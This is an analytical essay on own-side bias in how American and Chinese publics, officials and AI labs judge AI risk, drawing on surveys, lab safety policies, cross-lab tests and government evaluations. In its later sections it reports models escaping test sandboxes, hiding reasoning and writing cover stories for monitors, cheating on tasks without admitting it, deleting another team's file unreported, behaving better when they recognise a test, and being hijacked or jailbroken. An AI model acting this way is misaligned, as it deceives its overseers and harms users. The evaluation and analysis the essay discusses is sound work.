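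The enemy's identity had no significant effect on support. Chinese participants were more supportive overall, but people in all four countries responded in much the same way to the information about targeting risks, which is mildly encouraging given that they included publics on both sides of the rivalry. However, participants might have reacted differently to a named rival than to an "aggressive state". The researchers also never changed who owned the weapon, which a test of own-side bias would require.

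*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a larger survey, without random assignment. In January 2026, the researchers asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units with no human involved. Respondents in every country supported this last use least.

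People who saw more benefits in AI supported its military use more, as did people with hawkish views. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. The risks they asked about included loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity's existence. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity because the technology is dangerous.

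The deterrence argument could explain this result, but so could own-side bias, if people thought of the dangers as coming from other countries' AI and the military uses as their own country's. The six descriptions mention "the military" or an AI system without naming a country, so it is unclear whose AI respondents had in mind. In the United States and Britain, people who trusted the United States to behave responsibly were more supportive of military AI, which hints that support may depend on who has the AI. However, both the trust and the support could come from some other attitude.

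### American security practitioners

The best recent evidence on the views of people close to policy is *AI and the Future of National Security*, by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government. The think tank recruited them through professional networks, so the sample probably overrepresents people who already thought AI was an important policy issue.

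When the practitioners ranked AI's threats to US national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three. This is little evidence of bias, because an American attack on someone else is not normally a threat to American security. About 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected AI to reduce it.

They were also worried about loss of control. Their median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. About a quarter estimated at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050.

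None of the published results gives separate ratings for American and Chinese systems. The questions about hostile use name an adversary, and the questions about loss of control name no owner. Two practitioners could both answer 33% even if one thought the danger was the same everywhere and the other thought it lay almost entirely in Chinese labs. Separate ratings would show no own-side bias in the first practitioner and possibly a great deal in the second.

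Some answers suggest that these practitioners are not simply complacent about their own side. Many complained that the US government cannot test AI systems independently. Forty-two people answered an optional section on nuclear weapons. Almost none of them thought the government was ready to manage AI in nuclear systems, and the outcome the group feared most was an accident. But the practitioners could still judge China more harshly than the US without good reason. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues could have tested for this by asking a random half of them about loss of control over American AI and the other half about loss of control over Chinese AI.

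### Machine-learning researchers in 2019

An older survey comes closer to comparing the two sides. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey, conducted in September and October 2019, of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's best interests. The Chinese companies Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba scored significantly lower than every American technology company on the list except Facebook.

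The answers depended on where the researchers had studied as undergraduates, which is a rough guide to where they grew up. Researchers who had studied in China trusted both Chinese and Western companies more than those who had studied in the United States did, and saw less of a difference between the two groups of companies. Everyone was asked about the same companies, so at least part of the difference in trust came from the person answering.

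The American-educated researchers were not necessarily the biased ones. The Chinese-educated researchers may have known Chinese companies better or been too generous to them. Very few respondents worked in China, so most of the Chinese-educated ones had moved abroad and may not be typical of those who stayed.

AI researchers working in the United States trusted the US military on AI less than the American public did, giving it an average of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.56 from the public. They also considered managing the risks of US-China competition over AI less important than the public did. These responses are now seven years old and predate ChatGPT and the current rivalry over frontier models. They also don't measure how risky respondents considered any particular system.

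### The missing experiment

A direct test would be a swap test in which people in both countries rate the two kinds of risk separately. This would not be technically difficult, because Liu and colleagues already have the labels and Li has shown that parallel surveys in the two countries are possible.

Participants would read a page about an invented company's model, covering its capabilities, safeguards, and test results, including a failure such as an escape from a sealed test environment. The page would say that inspectors from both the United States and China had checked the results. As in the car experiment, each person would see only one version: a random third would read that the company was American, a third that it was Chinese, and a third that it was Swiss. A company in a neutral country makes a better comparison than Cheng's open-source community, because a community has no single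 owner to hold responsible.

For loss of control, the researchers would ask for the percentage chance that, within five years, the system does serious harm its owner did not intend. The question should name a concrete harm, such as shutting down a hospital network, because a question about extinction might get answers near zero for every owner and hide any bias. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, found that only 17% of 1,028 students surveyed at two elite Beijing universities were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race.

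The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Participants | American owner | Chinese owner | Extra risk given to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| Chinese | 13% | 11% | 2 points |

The Americans' 8 points might include a low opinion of Chinese companies that Chinese participants share. Suppose that people in both countries add *k* points to any Chinese system for this reason. Then:

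American gap = Americans' favouritism + *k*

Chinese gap = Chinese participants' favouritism − *k*

Averaging the two gaps removes *k* and gives an average favouritism of (8 + 2) / 2 = 5 points. This works only if the shared opinion is equally strong in both countries, so it would help to run the experiment in a third country, such as Brazil.

Hostile use needs a different question, because each side can be right that the other's system is the greater threat to itself. The researchers should ask how likely the owner's government is to use the system against a named third country, such as Brazil. American and Chinese participants would then be estimating the same event, though a gap between the labels would still not prove bias. If each group thought the other's government was more likely to use its system against Brazil, at least one group would be wrong. The researchers could then test whether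 giving both groups the same record of each government's conduct brought their answers closer together.

Chinese participants might hesitate to call a Chinese system dangerous. Corvino and Li raise this problem about their own survey, in which students gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment. A new experiment should pay people without collecting anything that identifies them. It could also include an ordinary product, such as a lift, and vary its owner in the same way. If Chinese participants favoured the Chinese lift just as much, their answers about AI would probably reflect general loyalty or caution.

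An experiment with about 400 people for each version in each country, or 2,400 in all, would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two owners. That difference is slightly smaller than the effect on trust that Liu and colleagues found. Recruiting that many officials and AI specialists would be much harder. If the 111 practitioners in the think tank's survey had been split evenly between an American and a Chinese label, the researchers could have reliably detected only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. A useful experiment on officials would probably need several institutions to pool their contacts, and at least one of them would have to be Chinese.

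## How AI companies judge their own systems and their competitors'

Frontier labs can run any test they like on their own models, so they know much more about those models' faults than the public does. They also have a great deal of money at stake. Some justify their work by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so a careful company should build it before a careless one does. A company that relies on this argument has a motive to think well of its own safeguards and badly of its competitors'.

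### The "someone less careful" argument

Anthropic's founders were researchers who left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Anthropic makes the current version of the argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

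OpenAI has more often pointed to China. According to Transformer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for billions of dollars of public money in 2017 and warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" that OpenAI had to match. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI wrote that the right policies would help "American-led AI built on democratic principles" prevail over authoritarian AI built by the Chinese Communist Party. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in that document, in which OpenAI used the rivalry to support proposals ranging from new data centres to looser copyright rules.

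Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay he described a strategy in which allied democracies would advance quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. His warning is about hostile use, while the company's policy is mainly about weak safeguards, which are dangerous whatever the competitor's intentions.

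The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI too, though with much less money. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The closest Chinese counterpart to the American argument may be Zhou Hongyi's. Zhou, of the company 360, argued that China needs its own version of Mythos as a deterrent. He could argue this even if he thought that Chinese and American developers were equally careful and their models equally likely to go wrong.

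### What the argument depends on

The argument holds only if three claims are true: someone else will build powerful AI whether or not this company does, that developer is more likely than the company to cause a disaster, and the company reduces the total risk by joining in, even though the extra competition may make everyone hurry.

Own-side bias mainly distorts the second claim, because that is where the company compares itself with a rival. A simple calculation shows how much can depend on it. Suppose that only the leading lab's system can cause a disaster. If the company stays out, a rival leads and causes a disaster with probability *r*. If the company joins in, it takes the lead with probability *w*, and its own system then causes a disaster with probability *o*. Otherwise the rival still leads, but competition has made it hurry, which raises its risk to *r*′. Joining in is safer only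 if:

*w* × *o* + (1 − *w*) × *r*′ < *r*

Suppose the rival's risk is 10% if the company stays out and 12% if it joins, and the company would have an even chance of taking the lead. If the company estimates its own risk at 6%, joining brings the total to 9%, so joining seems safer. But if its own risk is really 10%, the total is 11%, and joining makes the world more dangerous. The break-even point is 8%, so underestimating its own risk by slightly more than two percentage points would be enough to make the company choose wrongly.

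Anthropic writes that it broadly expects "to lead the industry" in practices that reduce the risks from AI. OpenAI says that even if it relaxed its rules in response to a competitor, it would keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. If five labs each believed they were the safest, at least four would be wrong, even if all had judged honestly.

This doesn't refute the argument, because a lab only has to be safer than whoever would take its place. The second-safest of five labs can truthfully say that three competitors are worse. But if it closed, its engineers and customers might go to the safest lab, and the world would be better off. So a lab that uses the argument should say which competitor would benefit if it stopped, and why that competitor is more dangerous. OpenAI has at least named China, while Anthropic doesn't name any rival in its policy.

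### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Both companies have written the argument into their safety rules. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

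The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it works only if the company can compare itself fairly with its rival. Suppose two labs follow this rule and each overrates its own safeguards by one point on a ten-point scale. Lab B releases a model with safeguards worth 6. Lab A lowers its own to 5.5, believing they are worth 6.5. Lab B sees its competitor at 5.5 and drops to 5, believing its safeguards are worth 6. Each lab thinks it is more protective than the other. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could stop the decline, but OpenAI would also judge whether that condition is met.

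OpenAI may not keep the clause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began revising the framework in August 2026. OpenAI was still applying the old version in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Later that month, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about a system's risks.

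Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The February 2026 version separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that Anthropic can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. An Anthropic employee points out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

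GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow in practice. But it also raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly with a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other developers' systems unavoidably pose. If it does, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. Otherwise, a company could make a dangerous system seem acceptable by comparing it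 with a more dangerous one.

Anthropic also makes some promises that apply only when it has good evidence about its competitors. These promises mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Evidence about competitors | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
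| Strong evidence that all those with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Uncertainty about competitors therefore leaves Anthropic freer to proceed. In the second case, weak evidence about a single competitor is enough to release it from the promise. Someone inclined to think badly of other labs would more often find their safety evidence unconvincing and conclude that the promise doesn't apply. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its judgement. It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to.

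### Who judges the competitor

At both companies, the people who decide how dangerous a competitor is work for the company or oversee it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a risk report, which the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" normally approve. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. This extra approval is a useful check on the two executives, but the board has a duty to the same company.

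Anthropic requires an external review only when a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information, but the trust can ask for one at any time. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. They are well placed to catch faulty reasoning about Anthropic's own models, but they may know no more than Anthropic does about a competitor's.

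AI labs have more evidence about their own systems than about their competitors'. A lab can test a competitor's public models and read its safety reports, but it can't see the competitor's unreleased models or failed tests. Its staff might assume the worst about what they can't see, or a competitor that discloses little might look safer to them because they know more about their own lab's failures.

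Anthropic seems to recognise the problem. It writes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and that third parties should ideally decide whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and proposed common rules for when developers must show that their safeguards work. Such rules would reduce a company's need to guess how careful its competitors are.

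### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025 the two companies ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results together in August. This is the best available evidence on how frontier labs judge a competitor, because each company could compare its own models with its rival's on the same tests.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for problems such as flattering users, helping people do harm, trying to avoid being shut down, and undermining safety tests. A model is aligned if it behaves as its developers intend. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reported that Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models. OpenAI's other two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, did worse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*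 (2025) says that these two and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and published their scores beside those of its own four models. The main findings from both companies were as follows:

| Tester | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment in general | o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures |
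| Anthropic | Helping with misuse | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse than Claude |
| OpenAI | Putting the developer's instructions before the user's | Claude did slightly better than o3 and clearly better than the rest |
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) | o3 and o4-mini did better than Claude, partly because of grading errors |
| OpenAI | Making things up | Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini answered more often and invented more |
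| OpenAI | Scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did worse |

Neither company declared its own models the overall winner, which is evidence against a crude bias in which each lab simply marks itself up.

In one jailbreak test, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden requests in about 20 ways and had an automatic grader score the models' answers. Claude scored slightly worse than OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the marked-down answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that the grader's mistakes caused most of that gap. The grader misjudged every model but made more mistakes about Claude, typically when a model redirected a request to something harmless without explicitly refusing.

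In one example, a landlord who despised babies, weak old people and people with disabilities asked what to tell them instead of the truth. Sonnet 4 refused to help him discriminate, and the grader passed it. Opus 4 told him to apply lawful criteria, such as income and rental history, to everyone, and the grader failed it. OpenAI corrected the scores in its competitor's favour, although publishing the raw scores would have given it a seemingly objective reason to call its own models safer.

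When a company builds a test around its own models, the results can be skewed for or against them. The grader may have suited the way OpenAI's models refuse. But the test of conflicting instructions was probably too easy for Claude. OpenAI's testers had found many of the hostile prompts by attacking particular models and then reused those prompts on the others, and prompts chosen because they work on one model will often fail on another. OpenAI said it had expected Claude to do well on this test for that reason.

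A company also has to decide what counts as a fault. OpenAI acknowledged that Claude's many refusals showed an awareness of uncertainty, but treated them as a limit on the model's usefulness and recommended that Anthropic pay attention to them. A lab that worried more about false answers than refusals might have ranked the same results in the opposite order.

OpenAI was less even-handed in describing each side's faults. It said that the problems Anthropic had found generally matched OpenAI's own research priorities, and that its newer model, GPT-5, had already improved on several of them. OpenAI knew only its own plans, but readers of its report would have thought that OpenAI's problems were being dealt with and Anthropic's were not.

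The exercise is limited evidence about bias. Both companies volunteered, and each knew the other was about to publish a review of its models. That gave them a good reason to be fair, which they wouldn't have when judging a competitor in private. A lab with poor safeguards would be less likely to take part. Both companies are American, so the results don't show how either would treat a Chinese model. OpenAI warned that the comparisons weren't exact and didn't justify sweeping claims.

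The exercise also shows only how testers reported scores once they had them. Own-side bias probably influences what executives believe about competitors more when there are no scores. The companies could easily have measured that bias by asking staff to predict the results before the tests began. If OpenAI's staff had expected o3 to beat Claude by 20 points on a test and it had won by 5, their own-side bias on that test would have been 15 points.

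### How OpenAI explained its own incident

OpenAI's account of the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face partly fits the tendency to blame one's own side's failures on circumstances. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that researchers could fully test their hacking abilities, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. It concludes that the incident shows a need for stronger standards "across the industry".

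Zhong Yan, writing on the website of *Qiushi*, used the same incident as an example of what happens when the United States leaves AI to the market. The company blamed the test conditions and a weakness that every lab shares, while a writer in the rival country blamed the American system. Both explanations could be partly right. The two texts fit own-side bias, but one company and one essayist are far too small a sample to establish it, and Zhong doesn't speak for a Chinese lab.

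OpenAI's industry-wide conclusion is also convenient for the company, because if the break-in is evidence that every lab needs stricter rules, it is no longer a reason to think OpenAI is worse than the others. To tell whether OpenAI applies a double standard, we would need to see how it explains a similar failure by a competitor, such as the sandbox breach involving Moonshot's Kimi K3. If it mentioned the test conditions there too, its account of its own incident would look like a sincere view of how such failures happen.

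However, OpenAI described the behaviour as misaligned and admitted that the models had also compromised parts of its own research systems. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it presented the incident and Astra's hacking ability as two signs that the risks from AI were growing. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its most capable models, and said it had lost ground to competitors as a result. It would have had little reason to take these steps if it thought its models were safe, although it also had a reputation to repair after such a public failure.

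### Employees who doubt their own company's models

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

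Some of the employees think researchers can solve the problem, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI's spokesperson said that its new safety requirements could delay releases.

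These doubts are good evidence that own-side bias varies within a company. The employees have careers and often friends at their lab, and they still think its models are dangerous. Their warnings are harder to dismiss as marketing than an executive's, because anonymous sources get no credit for them. Several said that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become, which suggests that a company's official view may be more optimistic than its engineers'.

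But we can't infer from the article how many employees share these fears, since worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. The article also doesn't measure own-side bias, since Mills doesn't report what the worried employees think of competitors' models. An Anthropic engineer could think her own company's model is unsafe and OpenAI's is far worse, with no good evidence for the difference. She might then want Anthropic to keep going for the same reason its policy gives.

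Some senior people have said similar things in public. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that AI development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to limit AI development across the industry. Neither man claimed that his own lab had the problem under control.

If they and the employees are right, the "someone less careful" argument is weak even if competitors are more careless. It depends on a company's systems being safer than the ones that would replace them, and worrying more about a model doesn't make it safer. A conscientious lab that can't contain its own model may be running nearly the same risk as a careless one.

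## What outside tests show, and how AI graders can tilt them

An official who rates a Chinese AI system as riskier than an American one could be right, and testing both is the way to find out. Outside tests help estimate the warranted difference, the hardest part of the bias formula to know. But most testers belong to one side, they often test American and Chinese models under different conditions, and many now use AI models to grade the answers.

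### American tests of Chinese models

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI openly works for the US side. Its mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the center's new name. The center's tasks listed there include evaluating "U.S. and adversary SI systems" and helping ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

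In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey an attacker's instructions to abandon the user's task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

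The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company, DeepSeek. The results were a good reason to be wary of those models, but they couldn't support a claim about Alibaba's, let alone a French or Canadian company's.

A model from another Chinese company did much better the following year. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested an open-weight model that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had released in June.

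| Test | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|
| 31 public hijacking attacks | None succeeded |
| Hijacking attacks that a program kept improving | Held out longer than other open models, but not as long as closed American ones |
| 30 malicious hacking requests | Refused most, even with a public jailbreak |
| 10 tasks that involved building a working cyberattack | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than American models, but less often than other Chinese ones |

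CAISI called the results "mixed". They suggest that Chinese companies differ considerably from one another, and they show that a tester that belongs to one side can still publish results favorable to its rival.

Neither evaluation provides much evidence about loss of control. Jailbreaking and hijacking tests measure how easily an outsider can misuse a model, and according to its mission page, CAISI is meant to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A model could resist every jailbreak and still try to escape from its developer's servers. The tests also don't measure what the Chinese government would do with a model, since it wouldn't need to jailbreak one that a Chinese company had built for it.

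### Whether the models faced the same conditions

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they can add system-level safeguards, such as a separate program that blocks questions about biological weapons. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested American models' refusals through the companies' cloud services, with both kinds of protection switched on. It downloaded the Chinese models, ran them on its own servers, and added no system-level safeguards. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the 2025 evaluation also used locally run models.

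CAISI had a good reason for this. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without extra safeguards, and a skilled user can remove the refusals that Z.ai trained into it. The comparison therefore shows what a criminal could obtain from each company. But it can't show which company trains its models more carefully, because only the American models had extra safeguards. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own online services might give different results.

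Three comparisons are possible, and each answers a different question:

| American model | Chinese model | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Public service with all safeguards | Downloaded model | What could a criminal get hold of? |
| Model without system-level safeguards | Downloaded model | Whose training works better? |
| Public service with all safeguards | Company's own online service | Whose service is safer for the public? |

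CAISI published the first and could probably have run the second quite easily, because it was already testing the hacking ability of versions of three American models without system-level safeguards. If it had also put the biology questions to those versions, readers could have seen how much of the gap came from those safeguards.

The difference between a downloaded model and a protected service comes from whether the model is open or closed, not from its country of origin. An American company that releases an open model also loses control of the safeguards. DeepSeek's American competitors in the 2025 evaluation included one open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but NIST's announcement gives only combined figures for the American models.

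A tester can also favour a side by choosing benchmarks after seeing the scores. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, it guarded against this by committing to its benchmarks in advance. DeepSeek's own report had shown the model competing with leading American ones. In CAISI's evaluation, the model did worse on several benchmarks that the report had left out, which may mean that DeepSeek picked tests that suited it. One of those benchmarks, PortBench, is CAISI's own and is secret, so companies can't train their models on its questions, but nobody in China can check whether the questions are fair.

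### When the stronger model is the more dangerous one

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI in testing Moonshot's Kimi K3. Britain is an American ally, so its institute isn't neutral, but it has less reason than CAISI to care about American dominance.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages, the best models gained the most serious kind of control over the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

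Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to see the most damage those models could do, so we can't tell from the results whose safeguards are better.

They do bear on hostile use. A criminal would find Kimi K3 easier to misuse than an American model with its safeguards on. But the American model would be a much more powerful weapon for a government that could get the company to turn those safeguards off. A test that the American and British governments ran themselves therefore gives some support to Zhou Hongyi's worry about American models scanning Chinese systems.

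### Tests in China

Chinese institutions also test models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, addresses loss of control more directly than CAISI's evaluations do. Its tests cover deception, scenarios in which a model tries to escape and copy itself, and agents that become less safe as they add to their own memory and tools.

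The laboratory's first edition, in July 2025, tested American and Chinese models and concluded that none had crossed its "red lines", the points at which it would consider a risk intolerable. A tester trying to make American AI look frightening would probably not have reached that conclusion. But the laboratory set the red lines itself, and lenient ones would also have made Chinese models look safer.

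Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that Chinese authorities had also started building a national benchmark to address problems such as data leaks and invented answers. If both governments test models mainly with their own benchmarks, each could honestly report that its companies do better, because companies tend to fix the faults that their own regulators measure.

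Other evidence suggests that Chinese and American models share some faults. Benchmark.pl's *Agentowa AI w Chinach potrafi kłamać i ukrywać porażki. Zupełnie jak amerykańska* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 200 documents. In tests, models that power Chinese AI agents had lied about their abilities, hidden their failure to complete tasks and got around some restrictions. The Polish headline says American AI does the same.

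*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models in a UK AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks without being told to, and most didn't admit it when asked. UK AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the limits of the task or did something the rules explicitly banned.

Models can also behave better when they recognise a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that the test scenario was probably fictional. If American models recognised tests in earlier comparisons and Chinese models didn't, some of the apparent American lead in safety may have come from good behaviour that would not have lasted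 outside the test.

### What companies disclose

Many safety comparisons depend on what companies publish, and Chinese companies publish little. The American research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Just nine models had results available by launch.

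This supports the complaint about secrecy, but it doesn't show that the models are unsafe or even that nobody tested them, since companies may have kept their results private. To compare countries, someone would also have to count American releases over the same years in the same way, including small models and minor updates.

Disclosure also affects safety scorecards. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade companies' safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored in the C range. The American companies xAI and Meta scored in the D range, along with DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

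The top three companies were all American, so an official could reasonably cite the index as evidence that the best American labs were more careful than the Chinese ones, but she couldn't use it to defend American companies in general. The experts relied largely on public information, so a company could get a poor grade because it was careless or because it disclosed little.

### Cheating in Gray Swan's tests

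The widest recent comparison of how often AI agents cheat comes from Gray Swan, an American security startup. In December 2026 it launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, one of which measures how often 20 models cheat while doing ordinary work. Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

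Gray Swan classes this kind of cheating as a loss-of-control risk because the agent does harm its user never asked for. It is much milder than an AI escaping from a lab, but more relevant here than jailbreaking.

These eight models are all American:

| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
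| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open models from China's Z.ai and Moonshot and from the American company Nvidia were among those that cheated most, but all of them cheated less than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

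A buyer who knows only that a model is American therefore knows very little about how often it cheats. Knowing the company helps more, though not always, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the first seven places, which is good evidence that these companies' latest models cheat less than Z.ai's and Moonshot's. An OpenAI employee who says so isn't showing own-side bias. But the two worst models on the list are also American, and an American official who concludes that American models cheat less than Chinese ones is overlooking them.

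Gray Swan is American, but that doesn't seem to have helped American companies, two of which came last. It keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. In its public contests, people try to break models without knowing which ones they are attacking, so they can't go easy on a favourite. In the November 2026 contest, American companies made both the hardest model to break, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, which failed in 0.3% of attempts, and the easiest, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which failed in 11.4%.

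### AI models as graders

A large safety test produces more answers than people can read, so testers often use AI models to grade them. CAISI used AI graders to decide whether models had complied with dangerous requests, and UK AISI used one to look for cheating. AI graders could introduce a new kind of own-side bias, because AI models show self-preference, a tendency to rate themselves, their outputs or their makers above others.

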